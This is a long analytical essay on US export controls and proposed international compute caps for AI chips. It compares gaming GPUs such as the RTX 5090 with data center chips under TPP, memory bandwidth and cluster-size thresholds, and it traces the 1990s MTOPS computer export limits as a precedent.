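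China's own AI chips are improving, but supply is short. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and already has very large orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, judged that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap would grow to seventeen times by 2027. A Huawei chip with a fifth of Blackwell Ultra's TPP would still have 12,000, nearly twice the RTX 5090's. A Chinese company that can get Huawei's chips therefore has little reason to build a large training cluster from gaming cards, but one that can get neither those chips nor smuggled H100s may still find it worthwhile.

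## Limits on chip architecture

A regulator could also limit the parts of a chip instead of its overall scores, so that any chip built for games is slow at AI. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, by the Princeton computer engineers Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), proposes such an "architecture-first approach". It would replace the test of how a company designs and markets a chip, because the seller's stated purpose doesn't matter if a gaming architecture can't do much AI work.

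### Simulating the chips that the rules allow

Ning and Wentzlaff worked out which features the export rules limit, then simulated many designs that comply. They estimated how fast each design runs a language model during prefill, when the model reads the prompt, and decoding, when it generates the answer.

Designers have a lot of freedom because TPP fixes only the product of several numbers:

TPP = 2 × blocks × matrix units per block × multiply-accumulates per unit per tick × clock speed × bit length

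For the A100, with the clock speed in trillions of ticks per second, this gives

2 × 108 × 4 × 256 × 0.00141 × 16 ≈ 4,990

To get below 4,800, a designer could remove five of the 108 blocks, slow the clock by 4 percent, or use 206 blocks with matrix units half the size. The formula doesn't include caches or memory bandwidth, so the designer can improve those at the same time.

The sanctions study probably used *LLMCompass* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a simulator that had already been released for this kind of work. Given a description of a chip, it searches for the best way to cut each matrix multiplication into pieces that fit in the on-chip memory, then estimates the time for arithmetic and data transfers. Simulating GPT-3 on four A100s takes about a quarter of an hour on one processor core, so one core could test a thousand designs in about eleven days.

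The optimized designs were 4 percent faster at reading prompts and 27 percent faster at generating text than a "restricted device baseline". This baseline seems to be a chip that the rules control, such as the A100, rather than one already weakened to comply. If so, complying with the rules doesn't have to make a chip slower at running models.

The 4 percent gain is about the size of LLMCompass's average error for language models, so it may not be real. The 27 percent gain is easier to believe because text generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth. Real designers can do better than 27 percent, since the H20 has more than two and a half times the bandwidth of a 40-gigabyte A100.

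### Why a narrow spread matters

Ning and Wentzlaff report that combined metrics gave "up to 42.4x narrower distributions" than theoretical computing performance alone. Each distribution is the range of speeds among simulated chips that score the same on the metric.

Suppose designs with a TPP of 4,700 generate between 20 and 62.4 tokens per second, a range of 42.4. If those that also have a certain memory bandwidth all generate between 40 and 41, their range is 1, or 42.4 times narrower. These speeds are invented. "Up to" means that other combinations of metrics narrowed the range less.

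The table uses four hypothetical chips to show why this matters for a legal threshold. In this example, a regulator wants to restrict chips that generate more than 45 tokens per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,700 | 800 GB/s | 20 |
| B | 4,700 | 1,400 GB/s | 35 |
| C | 4,700 | 2,000 GB/s | 50 |
| D | 4,700 | 2,480 GB/s | 62 |

A TPP threshold below 4,700 wrongly restricts A and B, and a higher one wrongly exempts C and D. A bandwidth threshold of 1,800 classifies all four correctly.

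Real chips differ even more. The RTX 4070 Ti and the H20 have similar TPPs (2,566 and 2,368), but memory bandwidth limits them to 72 and 571 tokens per second, an eightfold difference, when serving a single user with a seven-billion-weight model in FP8. The spread in training speed is probably smaller. The RTX 4090 and the A100 also have similar TPPs, and the A100 trained about twice as fast in the MEPipe experiment. Adding architectural features to TPP may therefore improve predictions of training speed less than the figure of 42.4 suggests.

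A narrow spread means that a metric predicts AI speed well, but a limit on that metric could still restrict every good gaming card if the features that make a card good at games also make it good at AI. The proposal therefore depends on finding features that AI needs but games don't.

### Features that language models need

The candidates include the size of the matrix units, the amount of on-chip memory and the memory bandwidth.

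Matrix unit size matters because a large unit uses each number more often. In a simplified picture, a unit with a 16-by-16 grid of multipliers takes in 32 numbers per tick and does 256 multiplications. Four 8-by-8 units do the same number of multiplications and have the same TPP, but they take in 64 numbers per tick, so they need twice as much data from the on-chip memory. A limit on unit size alone would leave designers free to add more units and the wiring to feed them.

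On-chip memory lets the chip reuse data that it would otherwise have to fetch again. Suppose the chip works on a square piece of the result, t numbers wide and t high. At each step it fetches t numbers from each input matrix, or 4t bytes in 16 bits, and does 2t² operations:

2t² / 4t = t / 2 operations per byte

The 32-bit running totals for this piece take up 4t² bytes, where t is its width, so four times as much on-chip memory allows a piece twice as wide and halves the traffic to main memory. An RTX 5090 needs about 117 operations per byte to keep its matrix units busy in 16-bit training, so t has to be about 234 and the totals fill only 0.22 megabytes. The card's L2 cache, the large cache that all its blocks share, holds 96 megabytes, so in theory a cache limit would have to be extremely low to slow training.

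Real programs use a cache less neatly than this. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), a later study from Wentzlaff's group, simulated an A100 and reduced its memory features one at a time. The table shows how much speed the chip lost when each feature was cut to an eighth, or when the delay was made eight times longer. Shared memory is a small, fast store inside each block.

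| Change | Loss in reading prompts | Loss in generating text |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory bandwidth | 63% | 17% |
| Main memory bandwidth | 34% | 51% |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% |

None of these changes has a large effect on both phases. A rule meant to make a chip slow at all language model work would probably need at least two limits, such as one on matrix multiplication and another on main memory bandwidth. The losses also apply to existing software, and programs written for a chip with a small cache might lose less performance.

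Ma and Forzani also ran six programs that aren't language models, including scientific and graphics programs. Most of the memory cuts slowed these far less than they slowed language models, although one scientific simulation also depended on shared memory. Disabling whole blocks slowed nearly everything. These results are encouraging for the Princeton proposal, but the six programs are small samples that NVIDIA distributes to programmers, not games. A smaller cache might slow a modern game even if it doesn't slow a sample whose data fits in a few megabytes.

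### Features that games can do without

The eight chips show how gaming designs differ from AI designs today. The second column gives the number of FP16 multiply-accumulates a matrix unit does per clock cycle, and the third combines each block's shared memory and L1 cache. The H20's matrix figure is an estimate based on its matrix and shader rates.

| Chip | Matrix unit size | Fast memory per block | L2 cache | Memory bandwidth |
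|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 128 | 128 KB | 96 MB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 | 128 | 128 KB | 72 MB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 128 | 128 KB | 48 MB | 504 GB/s |
| L4 | 128 | 128 KB | 48 MB | 300 GB/s |
| L40S | 128 | 128 KB | 96 MB | 864 GB/s |
| H20 | About 110 | 256 KB | Up to 60 MB | 4,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 512 | 256 KB | 50 MB | 3,350 GB/s |
| H200 | 512 | 256 KB | 50 MB | 4,800 GB/s |

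A limit on L2 cache size would be a mistake. The RTX 4090 and 5090 have more L2 cache than the H100, so the limit would restrict these gaming cards before it restricted the H100. Games benefit from a large cache because it makes up for slower main memory. The RTX 4070 Ti has little more than half the memory bandwidth of the older RTX 3090 but is about as fast in many games, partly because its L2 cache is eight times as large.

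The RTX 5090D V2 lost very little gaming speed, which suggests that memory bandwidth is a better metric to limit, provided that the rule does not restrict the cache.

Fast memory per block separates the three Hopper chips from the gaming cards, but the L4 and L40S pass as well because they use gaming dies. Under an architecture-first rule, this is a problem only if the shared dies are good at AI. The limits would have to be strict enough that BIS could accept the sale of an L40S to China, and the RTX 4090 experiments suggest that today's gaming dies are far from meeting such limits.

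### Slowing training

Ning and Wentzlaff's speed results are for running models, not training them. Reading a prompt resembles part of a training step, so a limit that slows prompt reading should also slow training. A limit that affects only text generation would matter mainly for reinforcement learning.

This weakens the case for a bandwidth limit if the aim is to prevent training. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes up to 1,365 operations per byte of memory traffic. At the RTX 5090's 16-bit training rate of 210 trillion operations per second, the card needs only

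210 trillion / 1,365 ≈ 154 billion bytes per second

which is less than a tenth of its actual bandwidth. Some parts of training need more, but a card limited to 154 gigabytes per second would be very poor at games long before large matrix multiplications had to wait for memory. The simulated A100 similarly lost only a third of its prompt-reading speed with an eighth of its memory bandwidth.

Smaller matrix units would directly slow training, but only up to a point, because the shaders can multiply matrices too. The RTX 5090's shaders can do 105 trillion FP32 operations per second. Without any matrix units, the card would still have half its peak rate for 16-bit training and about a third of its peak rate for the mixture of FP8 and 16-bit arithmetic used to train Puro-2B. Slowing training further would require removing shaders, which would also slow games.

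Cutting a gaming card's 16-bit rate to about a third by removing its matrix units would still be of some use. At the speeds measured for Puro-2B, training GPT-3 in 100 days takes 190 RTX 5090s. Without matrix units, it would take about 590, if the cards reached the same fraction of their peak. An H100 would have more than nine times the 16-bit rate of such a card for about four times the hourly cost, so a buyer with any access to H100s would have little reason to choose the gaming cards.

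### Neural rendering

The same cut would also slow games, because neural rendering uses the matrix units. With units a quarter of the size, a neural network that took 1 millisecond of a 10-millisecond frame could take 4, which would lengthen the frame to 13 milliseconds and reduce the frame rate from 100 to 77 per second.

On an RTX 5090, units of that size would slow FP8 training with 32-bit sums to the shaders' 105 trillion operations per second. Removing the units entirely would hurt games without slowing this kind of training further. But FP4 would still run at about 419 trillion operations per second, so the limit would have to be stricter for FP4 if developers started using it for most training.

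A bandwidth limit hurts neural rendering less, because the network that fills in a game's pixels is small and can keep much of its data in cache. Bandwidth is thus the feature that games can most easily spare, but it also matters least for ordinary training. Ning and Wentzlaff's approach therefore looks better suited to making gaming cards poor at running large language models than to preventing the cards from being used for training.

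### Designs outside the simulation

A simulated distribution covers only the kinds of chip that the researchers thought to include. If a company designs a chip with a different balance of parts, a combined metric that predicts speed well for the simulated chips may predict it poorly for the new one. Each added limit also gives designers another number to work around.

A limit on "cache" might not cover some existing chips. NVIDIA describes a newer Groq inference chip, the Groq 3 LPU, that uses 500 megabytes of on-chip memory as its main working storage. Software decides in advance what goes there, so the memory isn't a cache in the ordinary sense.

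*LIMINAL* (2025), a study of text generation, models several chip designs, including one with main memory stacked in three dimensions. That memory has a bandwidth of 30 terabytes per second, more than six times the H200's, but a capacity of only 36 gigabytes. A capacity limit of 40 gigabytes would leave the chip uncontrolled, as it would a gaming card.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units* (2025) proposes building a model's weights into a chip's circuits. The chip would never have to fetch the weights, which would eliminate the traffic that a bandwidth limit restricts. With earlier methods, hardwiring OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model would take at least 176,000 mm² of silicon, the area of 216 H100 dies. Such a chip couldn't be used for training, because its weights can't change.

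Automated design could make unexpected architectures more common. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) reports that automated systems found architectures two to three times better than human-designed baselines. The systems used general-purpose AI models without special training in chip design. A company could give such a system the legal limits and have it search for the fastest AI chip that complies.

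BIS could run the same search before publishing a rule. If the search found a compliant chip that trained too fast, officials could tighten the limits, then simulate games on the revised designs to see how much the change would hurt gaming performance. That would be better than basing a threshold on one existing product, as BIS seems to have done with the A100. But a company can keep searching after the rule is final, and it has more money at stake.

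### The cost of separate gaming dies

If a rule required gaming dies to have small matrix units, NVIDIA would have to accept slow AI performance in the workstation cards and data center chips that share those dies, or design another die for those products. The H100 wouldn't be affected, because it doesn't share a die with gaming cards.

A new die has large fixed costs for design, testing and the masks that print its circuits. If a variant of an existing design cost $200 million, it would add $200 per card over a million cards and $20 over ten million. The added cost per card would therefore be highest for expensive cards that sell in small numbers, which also have the most AI performance. NVIDIA would also have fewer uses for imperfect dies. At present, it can often use a large gaming die with too many defects for one product in another.

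Sharing an architecture between gaming and AI chips also helps pay for research. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, attribute the rise of general-purpose computers partly to a cycle in which a larger market pays for better chips, which attract more buyers. Gaming and AI have shared such a cycle. AI now brings NVIDIA far more revenue than gaming, so splitting the architecture would probably hurt gamers more than AI companies.

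The current rules, however, already waste money. Engineers usually try to get more performance from less power and silicon, so Ning (2025), in *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, finds the regulations "counterintuitive". For example, the density limit can reward a larger die with the same performance. In a talk on the same research, *Designing Computer Systems under Sanctions and Sustainability* (2025), Ning argued that architecture-first rules could reduce such costs.

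Enlarging the L4's die to meet the density limit would add about $105 of silicon per chip. A $200 million redesign that avoided this expense would break even after about 1.9 million chips. Gaming cards sell in those numbers, but a special version of a data center chip might not.

Smaller matrix units need no new security technology, and NVIDIA could introduce them with its next family of gaming cards. The last two families came out a little over two years apart. By comparison, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip meters, which count a chip's operations, would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to reach enough chips. Cards already in use would keep their larger matrix units, so buyers who wanted cards for AI would have a reason to stock up before the smaller units were introduced.

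## Limits on a cluster's total computing power

A regulator can also leave the speed of each chip alone and limit the combined computing power of chips that work together. Such a limit relies on gamers using one card each, while developers train large models on hundreds or thousands. An RTX 5090 has 42 percent of an H100's TPP. Under a cap of 16 H100s, a single gaming card would stay unrestricted until it was almost 38 times as fast as the RTX 5090, but a cluster of 38 RTX 5090s would exceed the cap.

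An official can check a limit on one chip from its datasheet before the sale, but to check a limit on a cluster, the official has to find out after the sale how many chips are in one place and how they are connected.

Some rules limit the total computing power a buyer or country can acquire, rather than the power of each cluster. According to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, a former US rule would have let approved companies from a middle group of countries buy up to 100,000 H100s or equivalent chips by the end of 2025. CNAS (2026) calculated that the January 2026 export policy could let China buy chips equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s. These limits don't require a definition of a cluster, but they count chips scattered across a thousand desktop computers the same as chips in a training center.

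### Definitions in proposals to halt or cap AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in California, has drafted an international agreement to stop the development of AI that is much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Any set of chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s would count as a "covered chip cluster" and have to be kept in a monitored facility.

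The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, or a TPP of 15,824. Sixteen H100s together have a TPP of 253,184 and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The team chose 16 as the threshold partly because of training time. Sixteen H100s running in FP8 at half their peak speed need 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Smaller clusters would also be harder to find, although the team thinks the threshold might have to fall to 8.

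An earlier version, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, limited only computing capacity. The memory limit is meant to keep developers from spreading a prohibited training run over several small clusters. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold the training state of a model with 80 billion parameters.

Consumer cards aren't exempt. The draft defines AI chips as circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", but says the term may also include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. Scher and colleagues see no "bright line" between AI chips and other chips, so they rely on the total computing power of any chips that could train or run AI. A studio that renders films on 38 RTX 5090s would therefore have a covered cluster.

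They expect little effect on hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and few individuals own that many. That reasoning is weaker for gaming cards, because 38 RTX 5090s cost about $76,000 at the launch price of $1,999, not counting the computers needed to run them.

The agreement might still cover single cards. Another article would require a new international body to authorize and track every sale of an AI chip. If the RTX 5090 counted as an AI chip, the rule would apply to a gamer buying a single card. The team expects inspectors to recognize current AI chips by features such as large amounts of HBM and specialized matrix units, and the RTX 5090 has the matrix units but not the HBM. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that nobody has written yet.

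MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. That range fits good gaming cards better than ordinary PCs. Measured by TPP, an H100 equals 2.4 RTX 5090s, 6.2 RTX 4070 Tis or 16 RTX 4060s, and many PCs have nothing as fast as an RTX 4060.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes much higher limits in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised in 2025), which would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and running a model at 10²⁰ operations per second. These caps apply to how hardware is used, while a separate requirement applies to the hardware itself. AI-relevant chips in a "high-speed-interconnected cluster" capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep calculating. Aguirre expects most buyers of consumer hardware to be "largely unaffected" because of the gap between their hardware and the chips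 used for advanced AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in its Plan A that AI chip factories, their customers and data centers register with governments. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the plan primarily covers special high-powered chips and that nobody would need a license for a laptop or phone. He offers price as a rough guide, since an H100 chip costs $40,000 and a cheaper device can't contain one.

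Alexander also argues that combining hundreds of smaller chips to equal one H100 would be very inefficient because of delays and memory limits. This is fair for phones, but three RTX 5090s exceed an H100's TPP. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, too many to use in secret. That estimate averages across all these devices, so it doesn't show how many top gaming cards would be needed.

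### Operations without a number format

Aguirre's threshold of 10¹⁸ operations per second doesn't specify a numerical precision. He equates it very roughly with 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. The H100 count matches that chip's dense FP16 rate, while the B200 count is close to that chip's dense FP4 rate. Reaching the threshold in FP16 would take about 440 B200s.

For gaming cards the uncertainty is larger:

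| RTX 5090 rate used | Trillion operations per second | Cards needed to reach 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | 3,352 | 298 |
| FP4, dense | 1,676 | 597 |
| FP8, dense | 838 | 1,193 |
| FP16, dense, 16-bit sums | 419 | 2,387 |
| FP16, dense, 32-bit sums | 209.5 | 4,773 |

The highest count is 16 times the lowest. US officials only partly solved this problem. In October 2023 an executive order set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed detailed rules. The wording, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, excludes sparse rates and counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. It also specifies operations "for AI training", but not their bit length. A cluster could therefore reach the threshold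 with anywhere from about 60,000 to 477,000 RTX 5090s, depending on which formats count as suitable for training. The president revoked the executive order in January 2025.

A threshold in TPP avoids this problem. For example, the November 2026 rule on remote access sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is the combined TPP of about 1,790 RTX 5090s.

### How many gaming cards equal 16 H100s?

Even with a fixed format, the answer depends on which property of the H100 the rule converts. For the RTX 5090:

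TPP: 253,184 / 6,704 ≈ 37.8

16-bit dense rate, 32-bit sums: 15,824 / 209.5 ≈ 75.5

Memory bandwidth: 16 × 3,350 / 1,792 ≈ 29.9

Memory capacity: 1,280 / 32 = 40

An owner could therefore have 37 cards if the limit were measured by TPP, 75 if by the 16-bit rate, or 29 if by bandwidth. MIRI's draft uses TPP and memory capacity, so the limit would be 37. The draft also gives the H100's rate in FP16 but doesn't specify the precision of the sums. Using the RTX 5090's faster rate, with 16-bit sums, the limit would again be 37 cards.

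The same calculation for all eight chips gives the largest number that stays within each cap:

| Chip | By TPP | By 16-bit rate, 32-bit sums | By memory bandwidth | By memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 37 | 75 | 29 | 40 |
| RTX 4090 | 47 | 95 | 53 | 53 |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 98 | 197 | 106 | 106 |
| L4 | 130 | 130 | 178 | 53 |
| L40S | 43 | 43 | 62 | 26 |
| H20 | 106 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
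| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 16 | 11 | 9 |

The draft's memory limit makes no difference for the three gaming cards, because they reach the TPP limit first. It matters a great deal for the H20, because without it an operator could keep 106 of these chips, with about 10,000 gigabytes of memory, outside the monitored facilities. It would also matter for rebuilt gaming cards. If a workshop doubled the RTX 4090's memory to 48 gigabytes, the permitted number of cards would fall from 47 to 26.

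Experiments suggest that none of the three conversions for the RTX 5090 is quite right for training. At the measured ratio of about 3.2 RTX 5090s per H100, 16 H100s are equivalent to roughly 50 RTX 5090s, between the TPP and 16-bit figures. At the speeds measured for Puro-2B, 37 RTX 5090s would take 13 to 16 days to reach 10²² operations, about twice as long as the draft's estimate for 16 H100s.

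No fixed conversion to H100-equivalents can be exact, because each added card raises the total by the same amount. In the Puro-2B experiment, 96 gaming cards trained only 3.2 times as fast as 24, although they count for four times as much.

### Where one cluster ends

Scher and colleagues count chips as networked if they are "physically co-located", if the total bandwidth between separate machines is more than 25 gigabits (about 3 gigabytes) per second, or if the chips are networked to perform workloads together.

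The team gives three H100 servers in the same building as an example of co-location. If sharing a building is enough, an apartment building whose residents own a total of 38 RTX 5090s would also qualify. The annexes would have to define whether co-located chips must share a room, a building or an owner.

The bandwidth condition has a similar problem. The team chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than individual internet connections outside data centers, but the draft applies this threshold to the connections' combined bandwidth. Twenty-six homes with 1-gigabit-per-second fiber connections would together exceed it, so a literal reading could count unrelated gamers in one neighborhood as a networked cluster.

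A developer could also stay below both limits on purpose. Suppose a company puts 37 RTX 5090s in each of ten buildings and gives each building a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. No building exceeds the cap, and the connections between buildings add up to only 10 gigabits per second. Low-communication training works at such speeds, so the company could still train one model on all 370 cards, which equal about 157 H100s.

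Only the condition about performing workloads together covers this case, and whether it applies depends on what the software does. The memory limit helps somewhat, because each building would have to hold a full copy of the model. Thirty-seven cards have 1,184 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model with 74 billion parameters. The draft also forbids owners from splitting up a cluster to avoid the rule, but an inspector would need evidence that this was their reason.

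BIS's 2024 proposal defined a cluster by link speed alone, as machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that if machine A has such a link to B, and B to C, all three belong to one cluster even if A and C have no direct link. Two data centers joined by a slower line are separate clusters, and a group of gaming PCs on home internet connections isn't a cluster.

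The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) points out that the executive order had used 100 gigabits per second. The higher figure made reporting easier to avoid. If it applies to each link, an operator could connect machines at 200 gigabits per second and have no cluster to report. That is 25 gigabytes per second, fast enough to send the 28 gigabytes of gradient data for an eight-billion-parameter model in 1.1 seconds.

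### What a regulator can observe

Scher and colleagues estimate how soon authorities could register clusters of different sizes after an agreement takes effect. The second column gives the number of RTX 5090s that would match each size in TPP.

| H100-equivalents | RTX 5090s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 236,000 | 0.1 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 23,600 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
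| 1,000 | 2,360 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 236 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 38 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 32 years | Never |

The training times assume H100s, and gaming cards would take longer. Satellites can find the largest sites by their buildings, electrical substations and waste heat. The team considers satellite images only somewhat useful for sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents and doesn't rely on them for sites with 100. For sites with 16, domestic authorities would depend mainly on mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand over chips, sting operations and black-market monitoring.

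Gaming cards are probably harder to find than these estimates suggest. Much of the search relies on sales records from chipmakers and server companies, whereas gaming cards are sold to many buyers through distributors and shops. The team wants governments to make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 5090s exceed that threshold, but if someone buys each card from a different shop, the shops would have to share their records to notice.

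Electricity use is weak evidence of AI training at this scale. Thirty-seven RTX 5090s draw about 21 kilowatts, or 510 kilowatt-hours a day. Ansari puts the training of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, at 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Ansari also notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation. No published study measures how often such readings would lead to false alarms.

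Cloud companies can see much more, since their billing records already show which chips a customer uses, how long the customer uses them and how the chips are connected. Ansari also describes software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when a customer divides the training among several providers. Cloud records also don't cover machines on companies' own premises, where a buyer could assemble a cluster of gaming cards without a cloud provider.

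## Fixed thresholds and improving hardware

BIS has used a threshold of 4,800 since October 2022. Graphics cards have kept getting faster, so a fixed limit covers more gaming hardware over time. The table shows the top GeForce card at the launch of each generation since NVIDIA added matrix units to gaming cards.

| Card | Released | TPP | Share of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 1,822 | 38% |
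| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 2,278 | 47% |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,285 | 110% |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 140% |

The first score uses the 8-bit rate that Tübingen ML Cloud's *Rtx 2080 ti* lists for NVIDIA's own version of the card. The others use the rates in NVIDIA's Blackwell white paper. TPP rose 3.7-fold in a little over six years, or about 23 percent a year, a rate that doubles it every 3.4 years.

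Most of that growth came with the RTX 4090, which more than doubled its predecessor's score, largely because NVIDIA moved to a much better manufacturing process. The RTX 5090 uses the same process. Its TPP is 27 percent higher, but its die is 23 percent larger and its power limit 28 percent higher, so performance per unit of die area or power hardly improved. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* finds the same slowdown in shader speed, which rose 132 percent in the 2022 generation and 27 percent in the next. NVIDIA can't enlarge the die much further, because 750 mm² is already near the largest size that can be printed.

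As of September 2026, NVIDIA had not released a generation after the RTX 50 series. According to a leaker, the RTX 60 series might not arrive until 2028 (Ahmed, 2026, *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*). If so, this could be the longest gap between generations in 20 years (GamesRadar+, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60-series graphics cards could be sidelined until 2028*).

An update to the current cards may come sooner. Hayton (2026), in *Nvidia's RTX 50 Super GPUs will allegedly show up in early 2027*, describes rumored models with 3-gigabyte memory chips instead of 2-gigabyte ones. On a card with eight memory chips, such as the RTX 5080, this would raise memory capacity from 16 to 24 gigabytes without increasing TPP. Gaming cards may therefore approach a memory capacity limit before they get much closer to a TPP limit.

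### When cheaper cards will reach 4,800

The white paper also covers three cheaper classes of card. The last two columns project when each class will reach 4,800. The first projection assumes the average growth over the last two generations, and the second assumes only the growth from the RTX 40 to the RTX 50 series.

| Class | RTX 30 | RTX 40 | RTX 50 | At the average pace | At the latest pace |
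|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,905 | 3,119 | 3,602 | Next generation | Second generation from now |
| 70 Ti | 1,392 | 2,566 | 2,812 | Second generation from now | Sixth |
| 70 | 1,300 | 1,866 | 1,976 | Fifth | Not for decades |

If the next generation arrives in 2028 and later ones follow every two to three years, the 80 class will reach the threshold between 2028 and 2031. The 70 class, which is closer to the middle of the market, won't reach it before the late 2030s even at the faster pace. The cheapest cards are even further from the threshold, and *NVIDIA priorisiert KI-Rechenzentren* (Niederste-Berg) reports a rumor that an RTX 6060 won't appear until 2029.

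A change in number formats could bring these dates forward. If the RTX 5080 ran FP4 three times as fast as FP8, as NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra data center chip does, it would score about 5,400 and exceed the threshold with no increase in FP8 speed. But NVIDIA could keep a card under the threshold by slowing its matrix units, as it did with the RTX 5090D.

These projections depend on the exemption in Note 2. Without it, the threshold of 1,600 would apply, and the RTX 5060 Ti is only 5 percent below that threshold.

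### Export limits on computers since 1992

The United States has had this problem before. In the 1990s it limited exports of powerful computers by their composite theoretical performance, a score in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, the score depended on both speed and number length. An operation on numbers of WL bits counted as

1/3 + WL/96

so a 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit operation as two thirds.

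*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes how the limits changed. The figures below from 1996 onward apply to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Announced | License required above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
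| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The government raised the limit seven times in ten years, almost a thousandfold in total. Five of the increases came within two and a half years. By 2004, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a license under the 1996 limit.

Officials set some of the limits just high enough to free particular products from control. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the 1999 limits, 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian ones, roughly matched computers with four and eight Intel processors that would go on sale the next year. Those computers would score about 6,250 and 12,251. The 2002 limit matched a popular server with 32 Itanium processors. The 4,800 threshold, by contrast, is just low enough to cover the A100.

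The official justification for the 1999 increase was that the computers had become too widely available to control, although the White House concluded that computers at any performance level had significant military uses. GAO criticized the White House for not assessing how those uses would affect national security, as the law required, and for never defining "widely available". Auditors made similar complaints about later increases. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the justification for raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS again focused on availability.

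The argument was also somewhat circular. Foreign buyers could assemble fast computers partly because the United States let companies export the processors, and American companies and their partners dominated the market. The same could happen with gaming cards. If BIS exempts them, they will become widely available in China, which will then be an argument for raising the limit.

Three reviews in 2000 and 2001, including one by GAO, recommended dropping MTOPS. They objected that it left out memory and interconnect speed, and that buyers could link several permitted computers into a more powerful one. Supporters replied that an imperfect measure was better than none. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold*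 (2006) confirms that the United States had switched by June 2006.

The new measure uses weighted teraflops, which are trillions of 64-bit operations per second multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The threshold started at 0.75 and had risen to 29 by October 2023, and a commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that it would soon be 70.

Consumer cards have stayed far below the newer thresholds because games don't need 64-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090 runs it at 1/64 of its 32-bit speed:

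104.8 / 64 × 0.9 ≈ 1.5 weighted teraflops

That is about 2 percent of 70, whereas the card's TPP is 140 percent of 4,800. A threshold lasts longer if it measures something that consumers don't pay for, but an AI threshold can't use the 64-bit rate because training doesn't need it.

### The Power Mac G4 and the PlayStation 2

A 1997 law set a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for sales to about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. In the summer of 1999 Apple launched a personal computer that exceeded it, the Power Mac G4, whose Motorola processor scored 2,469 MTOPS at 400 megahertz. AMD's Athlon, a processor for ordinary PCs, was also over the threshold, at 2,130.

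Apple used the restriction in an advertisement. According to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, the company claimed that the government had for the first time classified a personal computer as a weapon, and called Pentium PCs "harmless". Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* also describes the rule as a ban.

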